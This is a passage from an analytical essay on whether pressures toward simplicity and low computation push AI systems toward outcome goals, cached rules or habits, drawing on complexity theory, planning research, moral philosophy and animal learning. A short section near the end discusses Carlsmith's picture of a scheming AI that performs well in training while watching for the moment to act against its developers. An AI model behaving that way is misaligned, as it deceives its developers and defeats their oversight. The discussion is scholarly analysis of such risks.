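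The model would save even less if it needed the concept of honesty anyway, for example to predict what people will do, because its goal would then only have to point to a concept already in its world model. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^50 concepts to choose from, about a thousand for every parameter in the model, so a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a concept of average complexity takes at most about 50 parameters more than pointing to the simplest one. The 10 bits that specify the grid robot's exit likewise pick out one of the 1,024 cells on its map.

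Carlsmith puts little trust in this picture of labels and pointers, and nobody knows how networks store goals. But if the estimates are even roughly right, adding a goal to a model that already understands the world takes almost no extra parameters, and merging goals frees almost none. Replacing 1,000 separate values, at 50 parameters each, with a single one would free fewer than 50,000 parameters, or about one twenty-millionth of a trillion-parameter model. If simplicity does push networks towards a single goal, most of the saving would have to come from rules that the goal makes unnecessary.

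### Complex values

Some goals may have no short description. The complexity of value thesis holds that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so no short list of principles could capture them. An entry on the thesis at LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, gives the example of the desire to survive, which explains many human actions but leaves out much of what people care about. The entry also quotes the philosopher William Frankena's open-ended list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

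The entry also describes a second thesis, that value is fragile. If you get one of the ten digits of a friend's phone number wrong, you don't reach someone who is 90% similar to your friend. Likewise, a future with everything people value except novelty might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever. Shortening a description of human values could therefore produce a very different goal.

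A long list could still follow from a short principle, and nobody can measure the Kolmogorov complexity of human values because it is uncomputable. The entry's main theoretical argument is that natural selection may have given people a separate drive for each of many pressures on their ancestors, and then there would be no reason to expect the drives to reduce to one. The entry allows that the morally relevant values might still be a manageable subset. If the thesis is right, writing down human values from scratch would be more like giving every cell on the grid its own score, which took 8,192 bits, than like naming an exit. This is compatible with Carlsmith's 50 parameters, because a model that already understands people has most of this information in its world model.

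*Value systematization* also treats a value's simplicity as relative to the agent's world model. A value is simple if the agent can easily express it with the concepts it already uses to predict the world. In Ngo's example, it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. This kind of simplicity can also favour narrower goals. Suppose an AI system has learned to value acquiring resources and is then trained further in environments where money is the only resource. If "acquire money" is simpler to represent, the broader value may disappear.

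Ngo also doubts that simpler values would make an agent much simpler overall. A utilitarian has a single basic value, but needs strategies for many kinds of situation to act on it well, such as when to keep a promise or whom to help first. The agent may have to represent these strategies in its world model, which would then grow by as much as the values shrank. Ngo leaves the question open and suspects that answering it will take a more sophisticated notion of simplicity. On the grid, a robot that stores both the exit and its table of moves needs 2,058 bits, 10 more than the table alone. To do without the table, it has to store the map and the search program and work out its moves as it goes.

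## How much computation does an outcome goal demand, and can the answers be stored compactly?

The computation needed to choose a move from a goal depends mainly on the branching factor, which is how many options the agent has at each step, and the horizon, which is how many steps ahead it looks. An agent with three options at each step has 3 one-step plans, 9 two-step plans and 81 four-step plans. If it lays these out as a tree, with a branch for each option, it has to predict 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 situations to look four steps ahead. Each further step triples the number of plans, so there are 59,049 at ten steps and about 3.5 billion at twenty.

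Chance makes the tree grow faster. If each of the three actions can turn out in two ways, every step multiplies the number of possible histories by six, which gives 1,296 after four steps. The plan also gets longer, because the best second action may depend on how the first one turned out. A four-step plan needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 entries, one for each point where the agent may have to choose, and a twenty-step plan needs more than a million, while the description of the goal stays the same length.

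The grid robot avoids most of this work because many routes lead to the same cell, and its marking program visits each of the 1,024 cells at most once. But this only works while the number of possible situations is small. Suppose the owner adds 100 doors, each with a switch elsewhere on the grid that opens and closes it. A situation now consists of the robot's cell and whether each door is open, so there are 1,024 × 2^100 situations, a 34-digit number. The map grows by only about 2,000 bits, 10 for each door's cell and 10 for each switch's.

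### Planning in a compactly described world

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where a program can check a "yes" in polynomial time given the right evidence, such as a finished plan. PSPACE contains those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and EXPTIME contains those that it can solve in exponential time. Each class includes the ones before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class.

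In propositional planning, each situation is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as "door 7 is open". The agent can take an action only when its conditions hold, and the action then changes some of the facts. The goal is a list of facts to make true. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete if actions have chance outcomes and the plan must succeed with a given probability.

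| Do actions involve chance? | Limit on the number of steps | Deciding whether a good enough plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| No | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| No | None | PSPACE-complete |
| Yes | Polynomial | PSPACE-complete |
| Yes | None | EXPTIME-complete |

Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time program solves the problem in the last row. Nearly all mathematicians believe the same is true of the other rows, but nobody has proved it.

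Short rules can sometimes produce a long plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, but the player can produce all of them by alternating two rules. The player moves the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, then makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. So an agent with time to prepare can sometimes do the planning once and keep a short set of rules.

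### The 1989 debate over storing every response

Four articles in AI Magazine in 1989 debated whether agents could work this way in general. Marcel Schoppers had proposed giving robots "universal plans". *On the Size of Reactive Plans* describes a universal plan as a function from states to actions, so the agent decides what to do after each step instead of following a fixed sequence. The grid robot's move table is one example.

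In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg objected that most universal plans are too big to store. Suppose an agent has n yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings can occur, so it can face 2^n situations. Even if the only choice in each situation is whether to act, there are 2^(2^n) possible plans. Three sensors give 8 situations and 256 plans, while 30 give about a billion situations and 2^(2^30) plans.

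There are far fewer small circuits than possible plans. Ginsberg calculated that g two-input gates can form at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits, where n is the number of sensors and a is the number of actions. To match the number of plans with one action, g has to be about 20 million with 30 sensors and about 15 billion with 40. The number of gates needed nearly doubles with each extra sensor. Similarly, most strings have no short program because there are far fewer short programs than strings.

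Ginsberg's test case was a robot that has to stack nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 362,880 possible arrangements, and the plan needs an action for each. Interference makes choosing those actions harder. If a baby keeps moving the first block while the robot fetches the second, the robot could carry both at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. The best choice may depend on whose baby it is as well as on where the blocks are.

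Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg's count applies to arbitrary functions, whereas the functions agents need have a lot of structure. By the same count, vision would be impossible, because it would require a circuit exponentially large in the number of pixels.

Chapman also spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies a stack of labelled blocks. Chapman's example has 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10^56 ways. A circuit of 152 gates makes the decisions and controls a visual system that can put a few markers on the scene, move them and report what is under them. Blockhead marks the bottom block of the stack it is copying and finds another block with the same label. If other blocks are on top of that one, it moves a marker to the top of the pile and puts the blocks on the table one by one.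 It then adds the matching block to the copy, moves its first marker up to the next block and repeats. It never needs to represent the whole arrangement, because it clears a pile the same way whatever the pile contains.

The 152-gate count leaves out the visual system, much as the grid robot's 10-bit goal left out its map. Finding a block by its label is part of the problem, and the visual system does it in a single operation. Ginsberg had already complained about an earlier solution by Nils Nilsson, in which sensors directly reported how much of "fruitcake" was finished. Blockhead's sensors are less tailored to the task, and Chapman cites evidence that human vision has nearly all of the same basic operations. Blockhead also stores its markers' positions, so it can respond differently to the same scene at different times, which a universal plan cannot do.

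Schoppers's defence also relies largely on the structure of real planning problems. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) presents stored reactions as a way to use more memory in order to reduce the average time an agent needs to choose a response. Schoppers rejects both storing everything and storing nothing, and argues for storing more than Ginsberg would.

The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Ginsberg accepted that an agent might plan in advance for every reasonably likely situation, and discussed Nilsson's proposal that one of the stored actions could be "plan". In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that specify an action in every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning, and believed both sides accepted this distinction.

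Chapman was right that the count proves little about agents with goals. If a world and a goal together take m bits to describe, there are at most 2^m such pairs, and so at most 2^m optimal policies once we fix a way of breaking ties. More than 2^m different circuits can be built with m gates. The counting argument therefore doesn't rule out that every short goal in a compactly described world has a small circuit that achieves it.

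### Short goals without short, fast rules

Allender, Arora and colleagues proved in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (2002) that, given a standard assumption, some of these goals have no such circuit. They compare planning with colouring a graph, where each point must get one of three colours so that no two connected points match. A colouring can be very hard to find, but it is easy to write down once found. Under the same assumption, some optimal policies can't be written down compactly even once found.

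The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent whose actions have chance outcomes. Each consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. A factored process describes each state by a list of variables and specifies how each variable depends on a few variables from the previous step, so a short description can cover an enormous number of states, as with the doors on the grid.

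A policy here is a Boolean circuit that takes in the variables and outputs an action. A policy is "succinct" if its number of gates is at most polynomial in the size of the world's description. Allender and colleagues chose circuits because circuits can compute all the standard kinds of function used in AI and statistics, so if no small circuit works, no small neural network or list of quick rules does either.

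The assumption is that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, which means that some problems a program can solve with polynomial memory have no polynomial-size circuits. P/poly allows a different circuit for each input length, and the circuits' designer may spend unlimited time preparing them and build in any facts that help, provided the circuits stay within the size limit.

The proof turns a game between two players, Arthur and Merlin, into a world for an agent to act in. Arthur is a program that has limited time and can flip coins, while Merlin has unlimited computing power. Merlin tries to convince Arthur that a claim is true by answering Arthur's random questions. If the claim is true, Merlin has answers that will convince Arthur, but if it is false, Arthur almost certainly rejects it whatever Merlin answers. Adi Shamir and others had already proved that every problem in PSPACE has a game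 of this kind.

Allender and colleagues make Arthur's memory the state of the world, with one variable for each bit, and put the agent in Merlin's place. The agent has two actions, which send Arthur a 0 or a 1 on Merlin's turns and have no effect while Arthur is flipping coins or calculating. Each bit of Arthur's memory depends on only a few nearby bits from the step before, so the description of the world is short. The agent gets a reward if Arthur ends up convinced, which a single bit records, so its whole outcome goal is to get that bit set to 1.

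Suppose a small circuit played this game well. We could then test a claim by running Arthur against the circuit several times and checking whether Arthur ever accepted. Together, Arthur and the circuit would form a small circuit that solves the original problem. This is impossible if the original problem is a PSPACE problem that has no small circuits, so in that case no small circuit can play the game well.

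An optimal policy for this world still has a short description, because a program can search through Arthur's possible questions and Merlin's possible answers. But that program is slow, and as a circuit it would need a huge number of gates. A complete table would be fast but would need an entry for each of exponentially many states. The theorem shows that no optimal policy for these worlds is both short and fast, so pressure to save computation cannot always turn a short goal into a short list of quick rules. The agent has to keep searching, use far more memory or accept worse results.

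The theorem also rules out compact policies for these worlds that earn even a polynomially small fraction of the best possible reward, such as one part in n², where n measures the size of the world. Under a stronger assumption, it rules out even an exponentially small fraction. Paolo Liberatore independently published a similar result in 2002 with a different proof, but his result didn't cover approximation.

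These worlds are also structured, since every variable depends on a few others and the reward depends on one variable. Chapman's appeal to structure therefore works only for some kinds of structure. Blockhead's task is easy because most of the scene is irrelevant to the next move, whereas Merlin's best answer may depend on everything in Arthur's memory.

Mathematicians can prove limits on shallow circuits without the assumption. For example, constant-depth circuits need exponential size to represent the complex Q-functions in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, while polynomial size is enough for the dynamics and reward. But a function that is hard at constant depth can be easy for a slightly deeper circuit. The classic example is checking whether a long list of bits contains an odd number of ones.

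### How safe is the assumption?

Allender and colleagues call their assumption standard and widely believed, and it is weaker than the common belief that NP problems lack small circuits. Proving it would mean showing that every small circuit fails on some PSPACE problem. Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains why the related task of proving P ≠ NP is so hard. A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including neural networks with any weights, and nobody really understands why neural networks are so powerful.

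Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that established lower limits on the number of gates in general circuits for comparable problems grow only in proportion to n, the size of the input. The computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed an argument for a slightly higher limit in an OpenAI paper of November 2026. If the argument is correct, checking a list of n items for duplicates takes at least about n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a, but specialists still have to verify it. Both limits are far below what the 2002 theorem needs, which is a limit that eventually exceeds n², n³ and every other fixed power of n.

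There is now a proof of a limit that strong for circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of processing bits. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has a one-line definition. To calculate it, you pick one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the products for every possible way of picking. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that no polynomial-size circuit of this kind computes the permanent. So, at least in algebra, a quantity can have a very short definition but provably no short and fast method for computing it. This does not prove the assumption about PSPACE, which concerns circuits that work on bits.

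### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Many other estimates of how long problems take assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which an OpenAI model refuted in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is satisfied. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could do better than 2^(cn), for some fixed c greater than zero.

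Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), another post by Fortnow, gives the new running time as a polynomial multiplied by 2 to the power of roughly n × log log n / √(log n), where n is the number of variables. The exponent grows only very slightly more slowly than n, but that is enough to refute the hypothesis. If we ignore the constant factor in the exponent and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent equals n when n is 65,536 and doesn't fall to half of n until n has 78 digits.

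The refutation removes support from results that assumed the hypothesis, such as the result that finding a clique (a group of points that are all connected to one another) takes exponential time in the number of points. Computational Complexity stresses that such results may still be true. The same applies to a claim that some planning problem needs fully exponential time, if its proof relied on the hypothesis.

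The new algorithm doesn't speed up every problem in NP either. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through n cities, still takes roughly 2^n steps with the best known method. Translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

The planning results above still hold, because their proofs don't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They either translate one problem into another or assume that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly. P versus NP remains open, but even if P equals NP, planning with chance and no limit on steps would still be outside P, because EXPTIME contains problems that no polynomial-time program can solve.

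### Typical tasks and approximate answers

A worst-case result shows that a method must fail on some inputs, which may be unlike the ones an agent meets. The 2002 theorem guarantees hard cases at infinitely many sizes in a specially built family of worlds, but it does not determine how many gates a particular household robot needs. Allender and colleagues add that, for a suitable choice of underlying problem, a small circuit would perform badly on a non-negligible fraction of states. Those states encode difficult claims for Merlin to prove, and a robot fetching a cup may never face anything similar.

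Practical 3-SAT solvers illustrate the gap. They try values for the variables, and when a combination fails, they identify the cause and record it as a new condition to avoid repeating the mistake. This method solves many industrial problems quickly, even with a great many variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm that refuted the hypothesis will ever beat these solvers in practice. Fortnow also thinks P ≠ NP could be true while solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

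Accepting an imperfect answer makes some tasks much easier, but it doesn't help with others. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that rearranging blocks in the fewest possible moves is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. But a robot can put every misplaced block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any solution has to move it at least once, so the robot never uses more than double the minimum number of moves. Its rules are short, and it hardly has to search. In the Arthur and Merlin worlds, by contrast, no small circuit is guaranteed to get even a hundredth of the best possible reward.

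Trained networks provide evidence about tasks that nobody designed to be hard for them. Without tree search, AlphaGo's policy network plays imperfectly but well enough to beat most people, and it uses a fixed amount of computation for each move.

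## Does caching remove the cost, and are rules as cheap as they look?

AlphaGo's policy network can choose a move quickly because most of the computation happened during training. An agent with an outcome goal could also act quickly by caching its answers. Partly for this reason, Ngo stopped treating speed as the main constraint on simplicity.

Ngo had thought of value systematization as a trade-off between a simplicity prior and a speed prior. *Value systematization* accepts that broad values take more work to apply, as when a utilitarian tries to calculate from first principles which actions are good. But the utilitarian can cache intermediate goals and pursue them by default, which spreads the work over many actions. Narrower values can also be slow to apply, because they often clash or fail to cover a case. A deontologist, who judges acts by whether they obey moral rules, may then have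 no systematic way to decide.

Ngo now describes a tradeoff between simplicity and conservatism, which means preserving the values and goals an agent already has. It resembles the tradeoff in science between a theory's simplicity and its fit with the data. Utilitarianism is simple but has implications that most people reject, so Ngo thinks it appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than conservatism. Someone who extends their concern for friends and family to strangers also simplifies their values, but keeps more of their earlier ones.

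Conservatism doesn't depend on how many steps a value takes to apply, so the two accounts make different predictions. If agents keep rules because they are quick to apply, faster computation should produce agents with fewer and broader values. If agents keep rules because of conservatism, faster computation should make little difference, and an agent's earliest values should matter a lot. Ngo suggests that conservatism in neural networks could come from training methods that change weights only slowly, or from developers who want their models to behave reliably, but admits that all this is very speculative.

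### One search, many moves

When we compared the grid robots over 1,000 moves, the planner ran a new 4,096-step search for each move. This was wasteful because a full sweep from the exit numbers every open cell, not just the robot's own. If the robot keeps the results, one sweep gives it a move for each of the 1,024 cells, at about 4 steps per cell.

Amortising a computation means dividing its steps by the number of decisions that reuse its result. Over 1,000 moves towards the same exit, the sweep adds about 4 steps to each move and the lookup adds 1, so the robot takes about 5,100 steps in total. It would take about 4.1 million if it searched every time and 1,000 if it started with a finished move table. The planner, including its map, is 514 bits shorter than the table. Without caching, the table therefore scores better over 1,000 moves at any penalty above about 0.00013 bits per step.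 Caching raises that threshold about a thousandfold, to about 0.13 bits per step.

The saving depends on how long the answers stay correct. If a wall or the exit moves, the robot has to sweep again.

| Moves between changes | Average steps per move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,097 |
| 10 | 411 |
| 100 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 5 |

The designer's move table goes out of date at the same moments, and someone has to do a similar sweep to correct it. Counting one step per lookup leaves this work out. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) makes the same point about quick moral intuitions, which look efficient only if we ignore the reasoning or learning that produced them.

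Caching also helps little if situations rarely recur. A robot on the grid with 100 switchable doors would hardly ever face the same situation twice. No compact cache of good answers exists for the worlds that Allender and colleagues constructed.

### Where the answers are stored

The cached moves take up 2,048 bits, as many as the move table, but the designer writes only the goal, the map and the search program, which total 1,534 bits. The robot fills in the moves while it runs and stores them in working memory, which starts out blank and so adds nothing to the robot's description length. This robot has a shorter description than the move table and is nearly as fast, so Ngo's point about caching holds for it.

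A trained network's working memory is the temporary values it computes while processing an input, plus any notes it can write and reread. If an answer has to outlast these, training must write it into the weights. Storing the moves there along with the goal, map and search program would take 3,582 bits, more than either the planner or the table needs alone. Carlsmith likewise notes in *Scheming AIs* that a cached conclusion might start taking up the same sort of parameters as a goal. So caching in the weights saves time but uses the space that a short goal was supposed to save.

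However, Ngo proposes caching intermediate goals, which can take much less storage than a full list of moves. Suppose walls divide the grid into 16 rooms of 64 cells each. For each room, the robot could store one doorway that leads towards the exit, at 10 bits each or 160 bits in total. It would then search only its current room, which takes at most 256 steps instead of 4,096. Some routes might be longer than necessary, because the stored doorway may not be the best one from every cell.

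A commenter on *Value systematization* expects training to produce this kind of mixture. The commenter thinks training tends toward something like the smallest circuit for the whole system, and that this circuit usually stores some precomputed answers and isn't fully systematized. The commenter admits to not having read the research on neural networks and circuit complexity.

### The nautical almanac

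Moral philosophers have long discussed caching under other names. In *What Utilitarianism Is* (1861), John Stuart Mill answers the objection that nobody has time to calculate how each action will affect the general happiness. He points out that sailors use the Nautical Almanac, a book of astronomical tables, and "go to sea with it ready calculated". He argues that people have similarly had all of human history to learn that murder and theft damage happiness, and that they can follow rules based on such experience while keeping happiness as their ultimate goal.

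The almanac's calculations serve many people as well as many occasions, because a few astronomers do them for thousands of sailors. The almanac also expires, and its publishers issue a new one every year. Mill thinks moral rules can always be improved, but they have no expiry date to show when someone should recalculate them.

Philosophers disagree about how often people should go back to the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) quotes George Berkeley's strict answer from 1712, that the good of mankind should guide us when we frame the rules, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". Mill thought people should appeal to the first principle only when rules conflict. R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century British philosopher, distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, the "prole" follows learned principles,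 and at the critical level, the "archangel" examines them. Stenseke explains that the challenge is knowing when to think like a prole and when to think like an archangel.

The grid robot faces this problem as well. If a new wall blocks its route, the failed step shows that it should plan again. But if someone removes a wall and opens a shortcut, no step fails, so the robot keeps taking the longer route. It can find the shortcut only by searching again occasionally while its stored route still works. Stenseke describes a similar risk for people who trust their moral intuitions, since they may miss a better outcome that further reflection would reveal.

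Moral principles also have to be taught. Act-consequentialism judges each act by its results, and Hooker argues in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* that making everyone willing to decide as impartially as it requires would take enormous time and effort. "Do what is best for everyone" is a short instruction, but it is hard to get people to live by it. Rules take time and effort to teach too, especially if they are complicated, and each generation has to learn them again.

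Hooker also doubts that people could trust one another enough if everyone tried to calculate case by case. They need firm assurance that others won't attack them, steal from them or break promises. Rules therefore save computation for other people, who can predict a rule-follower without working out what that person will think best.

### When rules clash

In the comments on the post, Ngo illustrates the trouble with unsystematic rules using the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone acts. Deontologists will say that it is right to pull a lever that diverts the tram towards one person, and wrong to push someone onto the tracks to stop it. But they will also say that using a lever instead of your own hands makes no moral difference. Even a single rule such as "don't lie" can leave unclear what counts as lying.

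Several commenters reply that people handle such cases anyway. One points out that when deontologists' values conflict, they hesitate and then choose rather than shutting down. The commenter compares this to an agent that scores each action under both values and takes the one with the highest total. Another asks why clashes need fixing, since people routinely go with whichever feeling is stronger. Someone else suggests that people could add special cases, such as "in this situation, rule X wins over rule Y", just as chess players learn exceptions to their principles.

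Some of these methods are very fast. Suppose an agent has 100 rules and gives each a strength from 0 to 255. The strengths take 800 bits, and the agent can settle a clash between two rules by comparing their strengths. The agent is still following rules, because it scores actions without predicting their results. Special cases take more space. Recording which rule wins in each of the 4,950 possible pairs takes one bit per pair, and more if the winner depends on the situation.

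Ngo answers that such numbers only move the problem elsewhere, because the decision in a clash depends very sensitively on the exact strengths, and clashes are only a small proportion of the situations the rules cover. This is a good reason to doubt that the agent will choose well, but it doesn't show that the agent will be slow. Rules become slow to apply when an agent wants its answers to be consistent or needs to defend them to others, as religious scholars do. Ngo's point about clashes therefore applies better to people who argue about ethics than to an agent that never has to give reasons.

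When rules clash, an outcome goal can serve as what Mill calls a "common umpire". For example, Mill thinks concern for happiness can identify exceptions to the rule against lying, such as when the truth would greatly harm someone who is dangerously ill. Consulting the goal takes time, but this matters little if clashes are rare. An agent that looks up 999 decisions out of 1,000 and spends 4,096 steps on the other takes about 5 steps per decision on average.

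### How hard is it to check a rule?

Many researchers who try to build ethical machines believe that rules need less computation than outcome goals. Stenseke reports results by Felix Lindner and colleagues that support this view. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes the method, which expresses each moral principle as a logical formula and checks whether a plan satisfies it. One check rejects any plan that includes an act labelled as bad, such as lying.

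Deciding whether a plan is permissible under this kind of principle takes linear time, or time proportional to the length of the input. Under utilitarianism the problem is PSPACE-complete, because the program has to find out whether another plan would turn out better. For principles about avoiding harm it is co-NP-complete, so a program with the right evidence can verify a "no" quickly, but no known method finds the answer in polynomial time.

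The linear-time check is fast partly because someone has already labelled the acts. Deciding whether a particular remark is a lie may be the hard part. Stenseke notes that an agent can apply a stored rule in one step only if it recognises the situation correctly and the stored action is right in every situation of that kind. A self-driving car can obey "do not harm others" largely by avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom may not recognise most of the ways it could hurt someone. People find the law fairly easy to follow partly because lawyers and judges interpret it for them.

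Some rules require a lot of information about other people. In the simplest form of the golden rule, you check whether you would accept an action if someone else did it to you. This has the odd result that a judge who doesn't want to go to prison should never send anyone there. In a better version, you consider the preferences of everyone affected. With two possible actions, five preferences per person and 8 billion people, Stenseke calculates that this takes 80 billion checks, and you would first have to know what all those people want.

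Formal reasoning about rules can be as hard as planning. Many systems for reasoning about obligations extend modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In several standard modal logics, deciding whether a statement is true in every possible case is PSPACE-complete. Guido Governatori and colleagues built a logic of permissions and obligations that computers can process efficiently, but it can express only fairly simple statements.

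Acting on an outcome goal can take little computation. An agent that must choose one action from a list, and already knows how good each result would be, only has to read through the list once. The work grows quickly when the agent can combine actions. Four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 if the order matters, and 30 actions give more than a billion even if it doesn't. Stenseke concludes that there is no straightforward answer to whether rule-based ethics needs less computation, and that in many cases it doesn't. Most of these results concern the worst case, so everyday moral decisions may be much easier.

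Finding good rules for a whole society also takes computation. Traffic lights work because drivers have no reason to ignore them if everyone else obeys. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium, and a program can find one in polynomial time for many kinds of compactly described games. But in nearly all of these, finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total benefit is NP-hard. A society may therefore find workable rules far more easily than the best ones.

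### When a shortcut replaces the goal

An agent that looks up nearly every decision still has an outcome goal as long as the goal can change its stored rules, however rarely it does so. The grid robot with a cache meets this condition, because a blocked corridor or a new exit leads it to search again and replace its stored moves. If the designer deletes the exit, the map and the search program from its memory, the robot has only rules, though it behaves the same way until something changes.

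A commenter on *Value systematization* argues that an ideal agent would never confuse its shortcuts with its goals. Suppose someone who loves Alice and Bob is making plans that affect whole countries. Aiming for a healthy economy may be the most practical way to help Alice and Bob, because it is easier than tracking every effect on them. An ideal agent would keep checking that this still served the two of them. The commenter thinks that people lose track of which values were means and which were ends, and that the more they reason on a large scale, the more they come to value large-scale things for their own sake. This may be how some people move from deontology to utilitarianism.

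In this story, the cached shortcut is broader than the original values. In Ngo's description of a utilitarian who caches intermediate goals, the shortcuts are narrower. An agent that forgets what a shortcut was for could therefore end up with either a broad goal or a collection of narrow ones.

Ngo agrees that an agent with a perfect world model could keep its shortcuts subordinate to its goals, and that forgetting probably explains part of what happens in people. But Ngo thinks a stronger reason is that broader values are better defined, so people adopt them to make sense of cases their old values left unclear. The commenter replies that a preference for simplicity would have to be strong enough to override the values it simplifies, and that having no values at all would be simplest. Both argue from examples and cite no experiments on this point, though psychologists have studied habits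 that outlast the goals behind them.

Training could also turn a means into an end. Carlsmith notes that a schemer could cache the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it from its long-term goal every time. It would probably have to keep checking whether it was time to act against its developers, because the answer could change. But Carlsmith suggests that once the cached conclusion produces good behaviour, training might fix it in place and remove the goal that led to it. Ngo similarly suggests that if a hidden goal rarely affects what an AI does, it may be simpler for the AI to value good behaviour directly.

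Caring about the means directly may also improve performance. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people stacking bricks for a million years, one who loves stacking bricks and one who wants the pay at the end. Carlsmith would bet on the first, who might develop better instincts for the work, but gives this argument little weight because AI systems may differ from people.

Suppose a robot on the grid permanently stores its exit, map, search program and move table, 3,582 bits in all, and the grid never changes. Deleting the table leaves 1,534 bits, while deleting everything else leaves the 2,048-bit table, so pressure on length alone favours keeping the goal. But if the robot's working memory is erased after every move, it has to search each time without the table, and the table scores better once the penalty exceeds about 0.13 bits per step. If the exit moves during training, a robot that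 has kept only its old table heads for the wrong cell and earns less reward.

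## How do people and animals choose between habits and outcomes?

A habit is a rule that an agent has learned by repetition, such as turning left out of the driveway every morning. Habits are quick but go out of date, so a well-designed agent would sometimes follow them and sometimes plan. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) defines "well-designed" for an agent that needs time to think. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run would do better, on average, in the environments it faces.

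Russell and Subramanian apply this standard to whole programs because no machine can meet the stricter alternatives. A chess program that always worked out the best move, as the classical ideal requires, might take 10^50 times too long. A more modest ideal is to do the right amount of thinking before each decision, but working out that amount also takes time and is often harder than the decision itself. But every computer has at least one best program, because only finitely many programs fit on it. That program needn't contain its designer's measure of success, so it may consist entirely of rules. They agree with Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

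A simple machine may have several methods of choosing an action, each with a known running time and average payoff. If there is a fixed deadline, the machine's best program uses the method with the highest average payoff among those that finish in time. If each second instead reduces the payoff by a fixed amount, the best program uses the method with the highest average payoff after that reduction.

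Whether a habit or planning is better depends on the stakes as well as the time available. Suppose a habit takes 1 second and earns 5 points on average, while planning takes 5 seconds and earns 7. The habit is better with a three-second deadline, and planning is better with a ten-second one. If there is no deadline but each second subtracts points, planning is better as long as the penalty is less than half a point per second, because planning earns 2 extra points for 4 extra seconds. If the payoffs were ten times larger, planning would be better at any penalty below 5 points per second.

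An uncertain deadline can favour a quicker method over the most accurate one. In Russell and Subramanian's example, three methods take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The 7-second method averages 0.21, because 70% of the time the deadline arrives before it finishes. The 5-second method averages 0.25, and so does a program that runs all three, quickest first, and acts on the best answer it has when time runs out.

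### Rats and unwanted food

Experimenters test whether an animal is following a habit or pursuing an outcome by changing the outcome's value and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard test, outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it feel sick after eating them. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing no longer delivers pellets, so the rat can't learn anything new about them during the test. If it was pressing to get the pellets, it should now press less.

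Rats press less for food they no longer want if their training was moderate, but keep pressing if it was extensive. In a 1982 experiment by Christopher Adams, rats adjusted after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. The overtrained rat is like a grid robot that still follows its old move table after someone has moved the exit.

Brain damage can prevent this change. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* reports that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, still respond to devaluation after overtraining. Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum stops rats from adjusting. Overtraining therefore doesn't by itself destroy a rat's ability to act on outcomes, but seems to strengthen a second system that can take control of lever pressing.

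### The search for habits in people

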